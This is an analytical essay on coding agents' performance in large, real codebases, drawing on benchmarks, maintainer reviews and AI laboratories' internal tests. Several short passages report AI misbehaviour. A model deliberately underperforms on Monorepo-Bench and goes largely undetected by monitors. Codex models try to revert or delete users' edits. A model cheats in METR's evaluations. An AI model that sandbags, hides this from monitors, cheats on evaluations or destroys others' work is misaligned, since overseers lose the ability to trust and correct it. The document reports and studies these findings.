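Agents can still get badly lost when nobody has diagnosed the problem for them. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) gives agents a complete open-source repository and a request written in the voice of a product manager, a tester or another team member. In early trials, the two most common reasons for a score of zero were that the agent edited entirely the wrong files and that it kept editing test files until it ran out of time. In ISO-Bench, by contrast, the description named the bottleneck and agents usually worked in the right place. The wording of the request may affect whether agents find the right files as much as the repository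 does.

### Whether size itself makes a task harder

No public study appears to have varied the size of a repository while keeping the task the same. Comparing scores across repositories does not isolate the effect of size, because large projects also tend to have harder problems, more contributors and different kinds of users.

The SWE-bench family shows that agents can make small changes in large repositories. By February 2026 the best model solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that annotators expected about 90% of these tasks to take under an hour for an engineer who already knew the code. Fixes estimated at under 15 minutes changed 5 lines on average, and those estimated at 1–4 hours changed 50. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing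 PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows that passing the tests doesn't mean a change is ready to merge.

The scores are also no longer a dependable measure of progress. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified because models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training and 59.4% of 138 tasks it audited had serious faults (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

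Some evidence suggests that the arrangement of the code matters. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), agents had to find the files responsible for a security flaw. The study used 34 features of each repository, such as its number of files and the distribution of their lengths, to predict how well 27 models would do. It also included the number of files the agent had to find, which accounts for part of the task's difficulty.

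Agents did better when most of a repository's code was in a few large files. The hardest cases had relevant code scattered widely through the repository, and the scattering mattered more than the number of files the agent had to find. The analysis used about 40,000 results, but they came from at most 500 tasks, so it provides much less information about repositories than results from 40,000 separate tasks would.

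It makes sense that how scattered the relevant code is would matter more than how long the codebase is. A search for an unusual function name may return the same three matches in a repository of 5,000 lines or 5 million. But when the relevant passages share no name, as with the code that assumes AdamW, extra lines make them harder to find.

Evidence about integration is weaker. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) counts how often reviewers of a pull request mention existing code outside the change, for example to say that the author should have reused a function. For pull requests by agents, these comments were more common in larger repositories, up to the fourth of five size groups, but after adjustments the increase was not clearly distinguishable from a negligible one.

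A controlled experiment on codebase size should be possible. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same 33 tasks in two versions of each repository, one with cleaner code. Pass rates differed by only 0.9 points, but how often agents returned to a file differed by about a third. Code quality thus affected how the agents worked much more than whether they succeeded, and the same might be true of size.

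The training tasks in Feng and colleagues' T2J-Bench use only modules cut out of LLaMA-Factory, which provides half of the equivalent experiment on machine learning code. Running the same tasks in the complete library would provide the other half, and the difference in scores would be a direct estimate of how much the surrounding code lowers an agent's performance.

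## Comparisons with people who know the codebase

People also slow down in unfamiliar code, so a study comparing an agent with the engineers it might replace has to include people who already work in the repository. METR has timed maintainers (the people who decide what a repository accepts), asked maintainers to judge agents' patches, and run a trial in which developers used AI tools in repositories they knew well. Other researchers have followed a software company as AI came to write most of its code.

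### Five issues from METR's own repository

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* includes a small experiment on the code that METR uses to analyse its evaluation results. METR collected five recent issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes, and split one in two. The repository's maintainers fixed the issues and recorded how long each one took. Outside contractors and agents running GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 also tried some of them.

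Maintainers then scored the results as if they were reviewing pull requests. A change scored 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial faults, 0.25 if it needed small corrections first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

On the four issues with times for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, so a lack of general skill probably doesn't explain much of the gap. They often didn't know the tools and methods the repository used. One asked "what is DVC?", referring to a tool for managing data.

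The agents, by contrast, knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. Issue 11 required adding simple comments to ten Python files. A maintainer did it in about five minutes, while a contractor took 93 minutes and left minor faults. In about 30 attempts, none of the three models completed it.

### One agent with two time horizons

These times matter because METR uses human time to measure how hard a task is. For an agent with a time horizon of h minutes and a task that takes a person t minutes, METR's model is equivalent to:

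odds of success = (h / t)<sup>β</sup>

When t equals h, the odds of success are 1 to 1, a 50% chance. The exponent β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's data, models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so taking five times as typical gives β = log 4 / log 5, or about 0.86.

METR estimated o1's horizon at about 39 minutes. If Issue 11 is a 5-minute task, o1's odds are (39/5)<sup>0.86</sup>, or about 5.9, and it should succeed 85% of the time. If it is a 93-minute task, the odds are about 0.47 and o1 should succeed 32% of the time. It scored 0 in all eight attempts. The same calculation for all four issues gives:

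| Issue | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Success predicted from maintainer's time | Success predicted from contractor's time | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 85% | 35% | 0.875 |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 64% | 29% | 0 |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 85% | 38% | 0.85 |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 85% | 32% | 0 |
| Average | | | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

On average, o1 did about as well as the contractors' times predict and much worse than the maintainers' times predict, which agrees with METR's conclusion. Results on individual issues were less consistent. On two of the 5-minute issues, o1 did as well as the maintainers' times would suggest, and on the third it failed completely. The scores also include partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates.

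Maintainers' times may also be a poor guide here because all four are between 2 and 30 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data and finds that human time tracks difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink in that range.

If the ratios between the two groups held for other tasks, o1's 39-minute horizon against contractors would be 2 to 7 minutes against maintainers. A personal blog post, *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, argues that METR should therefore have compared AI with people who know the code, since most software development depends on that knowledge. The criticism is fair if the goal is to predict when an agent could replace a laboratory's own engineers. Contractor time is more useful for judging whether an agent could do the work of a skilled newcomer.

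Knowing the code also makes review faster. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score an attempt, while contractors took 8, and maintainers agreed with one another much more closely than contractors did. Even so, an agent that solved every 5-minute issue would save a maintainer very little time if each patch took several minutes to check.

### Whether the gap shrinks on longer tasks

The contractors' extra time looks more like a fixed amount than a multiple of the maintainers' time. They took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer than the maintainers on the four issues, although one issue took a maintainer four times as long as the others. If learning the code takes about 80 minutes, a 5-minute task would take 17 times as long, but an 8-hour task would take only 17% longer.

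METR found a similar pattern when it timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose time estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The other two, estimated at one to four hours, took two to three hours each.

This supports Lifland's argument that knowing a codebase matters less on long tasks, but the evidence includes very few long tasks. The fixed time needed to learn the code could also be far longer for a laboratory's training code. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* cites an estimate that onboarding a new employee can take from a few weeks to more than a year. An employee does most of that learning once, while an agent that keeps no notes between tasks has to learn the code again each time, although it reads much faster.

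### What passing patches lacked

Maintainers can also judge whether an agent's work is finished, which automatic tests may not show. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared tests with manual review on 18 issues from two open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000 lines. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

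An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the tests that the human developers had written for their own solutions. Its patches passed those tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR's staff then read one patch for each of 15 issues and judged that none was ready to merge, including the four that had passed every test. The faults were:

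| Fault | Patches that passed the tests (4) | Patches that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core behaviour missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

The reviewers estimated that the four passing patches would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, about a third of the time a developer had needed to resolve such an issue from scratch. This is a rough guess, and the reviewers didn't maintain either project, but if it is about right, the agent had done most of the work on those four issues.

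One task was to write a stdlib-js function that cuts a string without splitting an emoji or accented letter. The agent's version worked correctly, but it didn't use the library's existing function for counting such characters, and it checked its inputs unnecessarily. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. The reviewers thought a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

The agent failed more seriously on an issue from Hypothesis, a tool that generates example values for a given type and lets users register their own rules for generating them. The agent's two-line change added support for a new kind of type but ignored any rule the user had registered, so it failed two tests. The human developer's version looked for a registered rule first.

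These issues were about as hard as METR's self-contained tasks when judged by the tests alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on those tasks, so the formula above gives it a 44% chance of success on a 1.3-hour task. Adding 80 minutes for a newcomer to learn the code lowers the prediction to 30%. The actual result of 38% is consistent with both predictions because there were only 18 issues.

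Giving agents instructions written for the project, with good examples, might also narrow the gap between passing the tests and being ready to merge. METR suggests this could help but didn't test it. Most of the faults in the passing patches were breaches of conventions that a maintainer could write down in a page or two. Guidance that prevented the Hypothesis mistake would be harder to write, because the writer would have to anticipate which features each change might affect. Meta's context files have helped agents with poor search tools but not those with good ones.

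### Maintainers' verdicts on SWE-bench patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers weren't told who had written each patch.

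The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or apply different standards over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, scores based on the maintainers' decisions were still 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style or did not meet the project's standards, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem.

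METR also calculated two time horizons for each model, one from the tests and one from the maintainers' decisions:

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The choice of who judges the work can therefore change the time horizon about as much as the choice of whose working time is used as the baseline. These figures are rough because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and METR had to extrapolate. METR is confident that tests overstate the horizon by a large amount, but not confident in any estimate of whether the gap is growing.

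The comparison was unfair to the agents because they had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a reviewer and revises the patch. METR says that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems.

Maintainers in the study rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, which gives some evidence of how much revision the patches needed. When METR counted any patch at least 80% of the way there as a success, the models' scores were still only about half of their test scores. If most of the rejected patches had needed only a quick correction, this easier standard should have brought the two scores closer together. But the ratings are subjective, and only a study that let agents respond to comments could measure how many patches they would eventually get merged.

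Other conditions favoured the agents. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing patches in its earlier study. The changes were also small, with the human patches altering about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the August study. Working without the projects' usual automatic checks might have made the maintainers more cautious or caused them to miss faults.

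All five models are at least a year old, and newer ones may write code that maintainers accept more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already had fewer code quality problems than Claude Opus 4.

### Developers using AI in code they knew

An agent that can't finish an issue alone might still save time for someone who knows the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this at METR. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much, but few other studies have measured people with this much experience of a repository.

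The trial had 16 developers, who had worked on their repositories for an average of five years and made about 1,500 changes each. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The trial worked as follows:

1. Developers listed real issues that they planned to work on, most of which would take up to two hours.
2. They predicted how long each issue would take with and without AI.
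3. The researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue.
4. Developers did the work, responded to reviewers and reported their total time.

When they could use AI, most developers chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without it. The issues with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were slightly harder, according to the developers' predictions. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that AI made the work take 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

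Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Three concern the codebase: developers knew it very well, it was large and complex, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The slowdown was greater on issues that developers knew more about. The other two are that developers were too optimistic about AI and that its code was unreliable. They accepted less than 44% of it.

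This fits METR's experiment on its own issues. A maintainer who can fix something in five minutes may lose time explaining it to an agent, waiting and checking the answer. But the researchers didn't randomly assign familiarity or repository size, and they warn that the trial was too small for reliable subgroup results. Every developer worked in a repository they already knew, so the trial can't show how much AI would have helped them in an unfamiliar one.

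The 19% slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured also doesn't support a general claim that AI slows down expert programmers. They said at the time that more reliable models, better instructions or training on a particular repository could reverse the result, and that small new projects might already see large gains. The figure applies to tools from early 2025 and isn't a good estimate for current ones.

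### More pull requests at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines newer tools at a customer support software company where AI came to write most of the code. The study covers 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use.

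By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, and the pull requests had become larger. About 90% were labeled as written by AI. Some of the increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues also compared each developer with coworkers in the same month. Their main estimate from that comparison is 1.46 times as many pull requests, though developers chose when to start using AI tools and how much to use them.

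The extra code did get into the company's repositories. He and colleagues describe the share of pull requests that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. If those rates apply to the same months as the counts above, the number of unmerged pull requests per developer rose from about 2 a month to nearly 7.

The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, so there was no sudden increase in bad merges. AI-written pull requests also needed no more rounds of revision than others by the same developer. METR's agents could not revise their patches, whereas a developer at this company could answer the reviewer's comments and have the AI correct its code. This may partly explain why so much of the AI's code was merged.

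The standard for merging had changed as well. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic reviews rose from 19% to 84%. A high merge rate at this company is therefore weaker evidence of quality than the decisions of METR's four maintainers, who read every patch. The low number of reversals is somewhat reassuring, but it would not reveal that the code was slowly becoming harder to maintain, or that it contained an error nobody has noticed yet.

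AI-assisted code often gets little review in open-source projects too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the existing code got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The opposite was true for pull requests written without AI. Contributors with little ownership may have been making simpler changes, but they are also the least likely to know which unwritten rules a change might break.

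The pattern is less clear among AI developers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect the habits of a few very active people.

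The increase in output at He and colleagues' company also depended on the age of the repository. In repositories created since 2022, developers opened about 44% more pull requests once they started using AI. In older repositories the increase was 12%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no change. They see this as consistent with the slowdown that Becker and colleagues measured in mature projects.

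Age isn't the same as size, however, and the older code differs in other ways. Much of it belongs to a core Ruby system that dates from 2012, while the newer services use TypeScript, Python and Go. The tools may work better with the newer services' languages, or those services may be easier to change without affecting anything else.

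## Laboratories' tests and records on their own code

AI laboratories rarely publish results from the repositories where they do their own research. OpenAI has published the most, in system cards, which are the safety-testing reports it releases with new models. It has tested whether models can make code changes like those its employees make, and whether they can explain faults that once delayed its projects. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on the share of their everyday research work that agents now do.

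### Requested changes to OpenAI's code

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test called OpenAI PRs, which uses pull requests by the company's employees. Each task has four steps:

1. OpenAI restores a repository to its state before the pull request.
2. The agent receives a description of the required changes, written by a person.
3. The agent edits the code using command-line tools and Python.
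4. OpenAI runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The agent succeeds only if its code passes all the tests for that task.

By March 2026, OpenAI was using a test called Monorepo-Bench instead. The steps are almost the same, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the tasks as "pull-request style contributions" in one large internal repository. It isn't clear how many of the old tasks OpenAI kept, so scores on the two tests don't form a single trend.

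Monorepo-Bench is the closest public equivalent to asking an agent to add Muon to a laboratory's training code. Its repository is large and private, which public benchmarks can't offer. However, OpenAI's own models may have trained on it. The company lists its sources of training data as public information, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers, which neither confirms nor rules out the repository. A laboratory could reasonably train its agents on its own code, but the score would then be weaker evidence of how they handle unfamiliar code.

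A task's difficulty also depends on how much the written description tells the agent. Someone who asks for Muon might explain that the gradient buffer must keep whole matrices together, or might leave the agent to discover this. The second version is much harder, even though the finished code could be identical.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a change works in the complete system. OpenAI uses unit tests, and in SWE-Serve about a third of the patches that passed all the other tests failed in a running server. OpenAI also counts a patch as successful if it passes the tests for its own task, so the patch might still break another team's code. No maintainer reviews the result. Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the passing patches they saw, though nobody knows whether the same proportion would apply at OpenAI.

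### Faults that held up OpenAI's projects

OpenAI-Proof Q&A has 20 problems from OpenAI's own research and engineering. They are called "OpenAI-proof" because each took a team at the company more than a day to solve. Each delayed a major project by at least a day, and some affected the outcome of large training runs or product launches.

The problems include unexplained drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle bugs. The agent receives the code as it was at the time, along with logs and data from the experiments. It has to explain the cause but doesn't have to fix it. The score is the average success rate of a single attempt.

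Faults like these, such as a loss averaged wrongly across devices, make large training systems hard to debug. The test is easier than the original problem in one respect, because the agent knows that something is wrong, whereas BLOOM's developers did not.

The test may be harder in another respect. Amazon's debugging agent could rerun part of a failing job to check an explanation. OpenAI mentions saved records but no cluster for repeating the original run. An agent with only the records may be unable to choose between two explanations that fit them equally well.

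### Scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has changed its tests twice since August 2025. It replaced OpenAI PRs with Monorepo-Bench by March 2026, then dropped both Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A when it released GPT-5.6. It had introduced a new debugging test with GPT-5.5, before dropping the older ones. The table combines OpenAI's figures with its written descriptions of results:

| Model | Making a requested change | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Research debugging |
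|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI PRs: best so far | 2% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI PRs: better than GPT-5.1 | Better than GPT-5.1 | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI PRs: same as GPT-5.2 Thinking | 8.33% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 5.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Monorepo-Bench: 59.33% | 4.16% | Not significantly below GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Monorepo-Bench: 54.00% | 7.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Monorepo-Bench: slightly better than the models compared | At most 5.8% | 50.5% |
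| GPT-5.6 Sol | Dropped | Dropped | Better than GPT-5.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Dropped | Dropped | 78.05% |

Progress on OpenAI-Proof Q&A seems to have stopped early. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports "meaningful gains" over GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but OpenAI then found that GPT-5.2-Codex performed about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The later models in the table scored lower than GPT-5.2-Codex. However, GPT-5.2-Codex's score of 8.33% is equivalent to fewer than two of the 20 questions, so the apparent decline could easily be chance.

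The results for requested changes are harder to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it said Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, meaning it no longer distinguished well between strong models. Yet GPT-5.4 Thinking had scored only 59.33% in March, and GPT-5.5 did just slightly better than the models OpenAI compared it with. GPT-5.6 may have scored much higher, or some of the remaining tasks may have been faulty, which would put the highest achievable score well below 100%. OpenAI found many faulty tasks when it audited SWE-bench Verified, but it hasn't published a similar audit of Monorepo-Bench.

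### How to read 59% beside 4%

The two scores of GPT-5.4 Thinking suggest that agents are far better at making a specified change than at diagnosing a fault. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse on the code changes, as expected, but surprisingly did almost twice as well on the diagnoses.

The difference between the two models probably means very little. OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts, but the scores fit six attempts at each of the 20 questions, or 120 in all. Five successes would give 4.17% and nine would give 7.5%. So GPT-5.4 mini may have succeeded only four more times, which is two-thirds of the attempts at a single question.

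A couple of questions could produce this result. GPT-5.4 Thinking would score 4.17% if it solved one question in five of its six attempts and solved no others. GPT-5.4 mini would score 7.5% if it solved one question in all six attempts and another in three. Even if each model had attempted 120 different questions once each, two equally good models would score at least 3.33 percentage points apart more than a quarter of the time.

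The models' scores on Monorepo-Bench are also too close to rank them with confidence. OpenAI later ran this benchmark with 50 tasks and three attempts at each. If it did the same for GPT-5.4, the scores represent 89 and 81 successes in 150 attempts.

Chance can't explain the much larger gap between the two tests. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had solved 30 of 50 code changes and one of 20 diagnosis problems. The 95% confidence intervals would be about 46% to 72% for the changes and 1% to 24% for the diagnoses. The model really was worse at these diagnosis problems than at the code changes, but possibly because the diagnosis problems were harder in general.

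OpenAI chose the diagnosis problems because each had occupied a team for more than a day. It doesn't describe any similar requirement for the code changes. METR's time-horizon formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter:

1. A success rate of 59.33% means odds of about 1.46 to 1, and 4.16% means odds of about 0.043 to 1. The first are about 34 times the second.
2. In METR's data, multiplying a task's length by some factor divides the odds by that factor raised to the power of about 0.86.
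3. Length alone would therefore explain the gap if the diagnosis problems took about 34<sup>1/0.86</sup>, or 60, times as long as the code changes.

A ratio of 60 is plausible. If a typical code change took half an hour and a typical fault took four people an eight-hour day, the ratio would be 64. These times are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published real ones, and METR estimated its exponent from other tasks. But the calculation shows that the gap could exist even if agents were no worse at diagnosing faults than at making code changes that take people just as long.

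Flaws in OpenAI-Proof Q&A also account for some of the gap. OpenAI reviewed the test and found that some problems were unsolvable under the test's conditions, but didn't say how many. If half were unsolvable, GPT-5.4 Thinking's score on the others would double to about 8%. That score would match the model's Monorepo-Bench score only if just one or two of the 20 problems were solvable, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

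GPT-5.5's scores are the best evidence that "diagnosis" is too broad a category. OpenAI reports that the model scored 50.5% on the new test of debugging research experiments. It scored at most 5.8% on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, because that was the highest score among the three models compared. Both tests require a model to find the causes of real faults in OpenAI's research. GPT-5.5 found about half the causes in one set and almost none in the other, so it doesn't have a general inability to diagnose faults.

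The bugs in the debugging test took experienced researchers hours to days, whereas each problem in the older test had delayed a major project and taken a team more than a day. The low scores therefore seem to reflect the difficulty of OpenAI's most stubborn problems more than that of debugging in general. Those problems still matter a great deal to a laboratory, because one can leave an expensive training run idle or spoil its result.

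### The tests that replaced them

OpenAI's new debugging test has 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments. In 35 tasks, the model being tested has to find and fix a bug. The other six are alignment audits, in which it has to rediscover either a model's bad behaviour or a badly designed training environment without being told what to look for. These six are the closest of OpenAI's published tests to the situation of the BLOOM developers.

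OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 88%. The score is still good evidence of progress since GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a better ability to search large codebases, inspect experiments and identify likely causes.

In a separate analysis of GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how long each bug had originally taken a researcher. It counted any help that would let the researcher continue as a success, including a partial explanation, so a success could still leave work for a person. Even by this generous standard, the model was less reliable on the bugs that had taken longest.

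The rest of the new suite looks more like the starter scripts that this kind of work was supposed to go beyond. In NanoGPT, the agent gets one H100 and has to train a small language model to a required standard as fast as possible. For a baseline time t<sub>0</sub> and a new time t, the score is:

score = (t<sub>0</sub> − t) / t<sub>0</sub>

OpenAI limits the score to between 0 and 1. Cutting an eight-minute run to four minutes scores 0.5, and cutting it again to two minutes adds only 0.25. In RE-Bench's LLM Foundry task, the two cuts would earn the same amount. The best human solution on OpenAI's test scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline.

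OpenAI warns that doing well on this task doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and run pretraining at the largest scale. Another test gives the agent one H100 and five hours to improve a small pretrained model. OpenAI scores the agent by how much of the gap it closes between that model and a version already trained to follow instructions. If the pretrained model scored 20 on a benchmark and the instruction-trained version scored 60, an agent that raised the pretrained model's score to 50 would get 30/40, or 0.75.

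In a third test, KernelGen 1P, the agent has to write fast kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on an accelerator, for hardware that OpenAI designed. The agent can't rely much on public examples of code for that hardware, but OpenAI supplies reference material, correctness tests and a speed benchmark. These give it the quick, clear feedback that large shared systems often lack. The suite also includes 72 machine learning competition problems.

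None of these tests requires an agent to change the company's shared repository. OpenAI had sensible reasons for dropping the old tests, but it has not replaced Monorepo-Bench in its published suite.

The change also affects how much weight to give OpenAI's earlier safety conclusions. The company classes a model as "High" in AI self-improvement if it is equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer. For GPT-5.4, it used results from Monorepo-Bench, OpenAI-Proof Q&A and a set of machine learning competitions to rule this out. A low score on a test with unsolvable problems is weak evidence that a model lacks the tested ability. GPT-5.4 may well have been below the threshold, but OpenAI-Proof Q&A made the evidence for this look stronger than it was.

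Low scores from newer models could also be harder to interpret because a model might underperform on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do this on Monorepo-Bench and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught none of the deliberate failures, and the first stage of OpenAI's production monitoring caught 2.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't underperform even when told to. The Astra result means that a laboratory can't count on its monitors to detect whether a future model is underperforming on purpose. It isn't evidence that any published score is too low, because Astra was told to underperform.

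### Editing code while someone else changes it

Engineers at a laboratory keep changing the repository while an agent works on it. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to try destructive actions, such as reverting or deleting files, when they came across edits a user had made during the session.

To correct this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model scored 0.75 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex and 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, but still failed about a quarter of the test.

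OpenAI later trained its agents to undo their own changes after a long session without undoing other people's. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did much better at this than earlier models. An agent that can't do this would disrupt work in any repository where several agents and engineers work at once.

These tests check whether the agent leaves another person's work intact, which is only part of integration. If a colleague reorganised the gradient buffer while an agent was adding Muon, their edits might touch different files and merge without conflict, but the optimiser could still receive pieces of matrices instead of whole ones. To prevent that, the agent would have to notice the colleague's change and understand why it mattered.

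### Records of everyday work

Tests use a fixed set of tasks, but laboratories also have records of what agents do for their staff. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for its Codex agent, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison measures how safely the agents behave, not the share of tasks they completed correctly.

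The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, after a researcher gave Sol a prompt. Post-training is the stage after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this work.

This is impressive because the agent was working with a laboratory's own training system. The Decoder calls the prompt fairly underspecified, but the prompt covered training configurations, GPU choice, launching scripts and checking the run, so the researcher had given the agent some knowledge a newcomer would lack. This is also a single case that OpenAI chose to present, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed.

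Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure excludes code that Claude wrote but Anthropic didn't merge.

A second measure covers AI research and development more generally. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means taking the main role while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which allowed it to classify large amounts, but errors in the models' judgement could affect the result. A consistent error would distort the trend less than the 26% figure.

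OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the company's research priorities.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September 2026 article in Help Net Security, reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the 4–8 hour range still needed human intervention. If agents succeeded on 60% of all tasks in this range, for example, they would have finished fewer than 30% without help. An intervention could be anything from answering a simple question to rescuing a failed experiment, which take very different amounts of human effort.

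The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical that these results show rapid progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's chart of performance on real research tasks as flat. A flat line is hard to interpret if researchers choose the tasks, because people tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can keep the success rate level. OpenAI's debugging scores, which come from the same 41 tasks each time, rose considerably between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

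Outside evaluators see only part of this work. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. According to OpenAI, METR didn't consider its own time-horizon result for the model robust, because the model cheated unusually often. METR instead based its judgement on other evaluations and on incident reports OpenAI had shared.

### What a share of the work leaves out

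The 80% figure doesn't show how much work Claude has taken over from people. If engineers who used to write 100 lines a day still write 100 and Claude adds 400, Claude's share is 80% and the company produces five times as much code as before. If they now write 20 and Claude writes 80, Claude's share is also 80%, but the company produces the same amount of code as before. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI came to write most pull requests, but the number of pull requests per developer rose far less than that share might suggest.

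Human repairs can also barely register in a line count. Suppose Claude writes a 500-line patch that averages the loss incorrectly across devices, and an engineer spends two days finding the mistake and changes five lines. By line count, Claude would have written 99% of the patch, although it was unusable until the engineer fixed it.

Staff also decide which tasks to give an agent, and they will begin with those they expect it to handle, such as changes with clear instructions and good tests. A rising share could mean that the agent has become more capable, that people have learned what it can do, or that managers have encouraged its use. A laboratory could separate these explanations by assigning some tasks to agents at random and recording how much staff time each one took, including review and later repairs.

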